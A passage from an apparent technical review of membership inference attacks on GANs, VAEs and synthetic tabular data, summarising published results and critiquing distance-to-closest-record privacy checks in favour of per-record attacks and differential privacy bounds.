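The score also misses duplicates. If an image appears twice, about nine in ten of the models trained without one copy still train on the other, so the image's density hardly falls. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately set duplicates aside to study memorization where data are sparse. Their score describes the training procedure, not any one released model. It also requires a density, so it does not apply directly to a GAN.

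### Asking whether a record was used

Membership inference doesn't require a density. An attacker has a candidate record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Success can be harmful, for example by revealing a person's diagnosis when everyone in the training set has the same disease. It also shows that the model or its output depends on the training records, whether or not the model reproduces any of them.

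Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *LOGAN*, tested two kinds of access to GANs and to a GAN–VAE hybrid. With full access, they ranked candidate images by the GAN's discriminator scores, which tend to be higher for training images. With samples only, they trained a new GAN on the target's output and used its discriminator instead.

The target models trained on a random 10% of either a face dataset or CIFAR-10, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The original discriminator identified all the members for DCGAN when training ran long enough. Accuracy was lower for BEGAN, another GAN, at 62% for faces and 19% for CIFAR-10. An attack using only samples reached about 40% accuracy against DCGAN on both datasets. Ranking candidates by their average distance to the generated images did no better than guessing.

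*Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau, 2019) found that distance does carry information if the attacker considers only the closest samples. Its Monte Carlo attack draws a million samples and counts how many fall very near each candidate. A second attack, for VAEs only, measures how accurately the encoder and decoder reconstruct a candidate.

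The models were trained on a tenth of each dataset. Half the candidates came from the training set, so guessing would score 50%. For GANs, the results in the last column of the table come from using the discriminator, as Hayes and colleagues did.

| Data | Model | Samples only | With access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 59.9% | 70.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | GAN | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE | 54.3% | 56.9% |
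| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 51.3% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 51.8% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, access to the model revealed nearly everything about individual images, but the samples revealed almost nothing because they were too blurry for any of them to come very close to a training image. The discriminator and the encoder play no part in generating images, so the results from model access mainly show the danger of releasing those networks and don't show that the generator or decoder had memorized the images.

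The Monte Carlo attack's accuracy against the MNIST VAE rose as Hilprecht and colleagues drew more samples, up to a million, but ten million gave about the same accuracy, 60%. Combining evidence across candidates helped much more. Given 100 training images and 100 new ones, the attack correctly identified the training group 99.75% of the time for the VAE and 75% for the GAN.

VAEs leaked more than GANs in these experiments. Training on more data reduced the leakage. When the MNIST VAE trained on 40% of the data instead of 10%, the samples-only attack fell from 60% to 51% and the reconstruction attack from 70% to 57%.

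### Tables that pass a distance check

Companies that sell synthetic versions of personal records often test them with a simpler measure, the distance to closest record (DCR), which is the distance from a synthetic row to the nearest row of the training table. In a common test, the synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is at least as large as the 5th percentile for held-out rows.

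The table can pass the test even if 4% of the synthetic rows are exact copies of training rows, as long as the other rows are far enough from the training data. Counting exact matches would catch these copies, but not if one value in each had been altered.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested whether passing tables are private. They combined three generators, including the GAN CTGAN, with three collections of personal records, giving nine setups and more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In each setup they attacked 100 records chosen for their likely vulnerability. For each record, they trained 1,000 models on other data, adding the record for half of them, and trained a classifier to detect from a model's output whether the record had been included. They then tested the classifier on tables from another 1,000 models.

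In seven of the nine setups, every table passed the DCR test and two related checks, but the attacks still worked on many of the records. Yao and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a table made with the record higher than one made without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In most setups, a substantial share of the records had an AUC of at least 0.6, and some exceeded 0.8.

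Choosing vulnerable records could have exaggerated the risk, so in one setup, where a Bayesian network generated census records, Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. Almost none would score that high by chance. But 1,000 records is a small training set, and experiments by Hilprecht and colleagues suggest that a larger one would leak less.

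Yao and colleagues also report that the average DCR did not correlate with the attack's success across records. But the tables they compared came from training sets that differed by about one record, so their average distances could hardly vary. The attack's high success on tables that passed is much stronger evidence against using DCR to certify privacy than this lack of correlation.

A synthetic table can reveal that a record was in the training data even if no row resembles that record. For example, the most vulnerable record was the only one in the whole census collection with "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN's training data included the record, and in none when it did not. Anyone who knew the person was unique in this way could infer membership from a single cell.

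DCR misses this because it adds up differences over all the columns. Suppose one synthetic row has the rare country but differs from the real person's record in eight other columns, while another has a common country and differs in only three columns in all. The second row is closer, although only the first reveals the real person. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the rows with the rare value were not the closest to the original record.

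Later work on synthetic data draws a similar conclusion. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) calls distance-based metrics poor indicators of the true risk. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an exact match doesn't prove memorization either, because two people can have the same values in every column.

Distances can still be useful when measured for individual records instead of a whole table. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) measured the distance from each real record to its nearest synthetic one, and estimated how these distances were distributed for records in the training set and records outside it. On hospital records, this method identified training records with 76% accuracy for CTGAN and 89% for TVAE, a VAE for tables. On UK census records,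 accuracy was 50% for both models, the same as guessing.

### What it costs to attack, and what a failed attack is worth

The attack in *The DCR Delusion* needs about 2,000 trained models to assess one record, which is practical for a small table but not for a large image generator. Pathak and colleagues report that their method is about 200,000 times faster on average than attacks of this kind, because it trains no extra models. *ReMIA* (2026) also proposes an alternative to membership inference for synthetic data that takes less computation.

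Methods that need less computation can introduce bias. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) defines memorization as the causal effect of including a data point in training, and examines two ways to avoid repeated retraining. The first trains a single model on a random selection of records, but the records then affect each other's results. If only one of two nearly identical candidates is included, the other may look like a member too. The second tests a finished model on whatever members and non-members are available, so it has the same weakness as a swap test without a random split.

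Hayes and colleagues' highest samples-only result for faces was 63%, when the training set consisted of the ten people with the most photographs. Their attack reached about 40% when the training set was a random tenth of the collection. The higher result may not show that the attack detected which photographs the model was trained on, because an attack could score well on the ten-person set just by recognising which people the model generates.

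A failed attack is hard to interpret because it may only have been weak. On the MNIST VAE, an attack using a million samples had 60% accuracy, while one with access to the model had 70%, so an auditor with only samples would have underestimated what the full model reveals. The elaborate attack on the Dutch record had an AUC of 0.94, but just checking whether the rare country appears would give 0.96 at the rates that Yao and colleagues report.

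*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a membership test using a diffusion model's internal scores began to work well before copies appeared in the output. At that stage, checking samples for copies would reveal little about what could already be learned from the model's weights.

Differential privacy gives a limit that does not depend on the attack. It requires a training procedure with enough randomness that including or excluding any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Nnona (2026), in *CoRTeC*, which generates synthetic tables from noisy counts, gives the consequence for membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most

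$$\frac{e^\varepsilon-1}{e^\varepsilon+1},$$

which is 0.762 for $\varepsilon=2$. The definition is stricter for attacks that rarely accuse a non-member. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 7.4%. No finite $\varepsilon$ would allow a value to appear in 92% of tables with a record and never without it.

Most GANs and VAEs have no such guarantee, so an auditor has to rely on attacks. Nnona recommends testing the attack on a positive control, a case where it should succeed. For a GAN or VAE, this could be a copy of the model trained on far too few examples. If the attack can't identify training examples even in that copy, its failure on the real model is not evidence of privacy.
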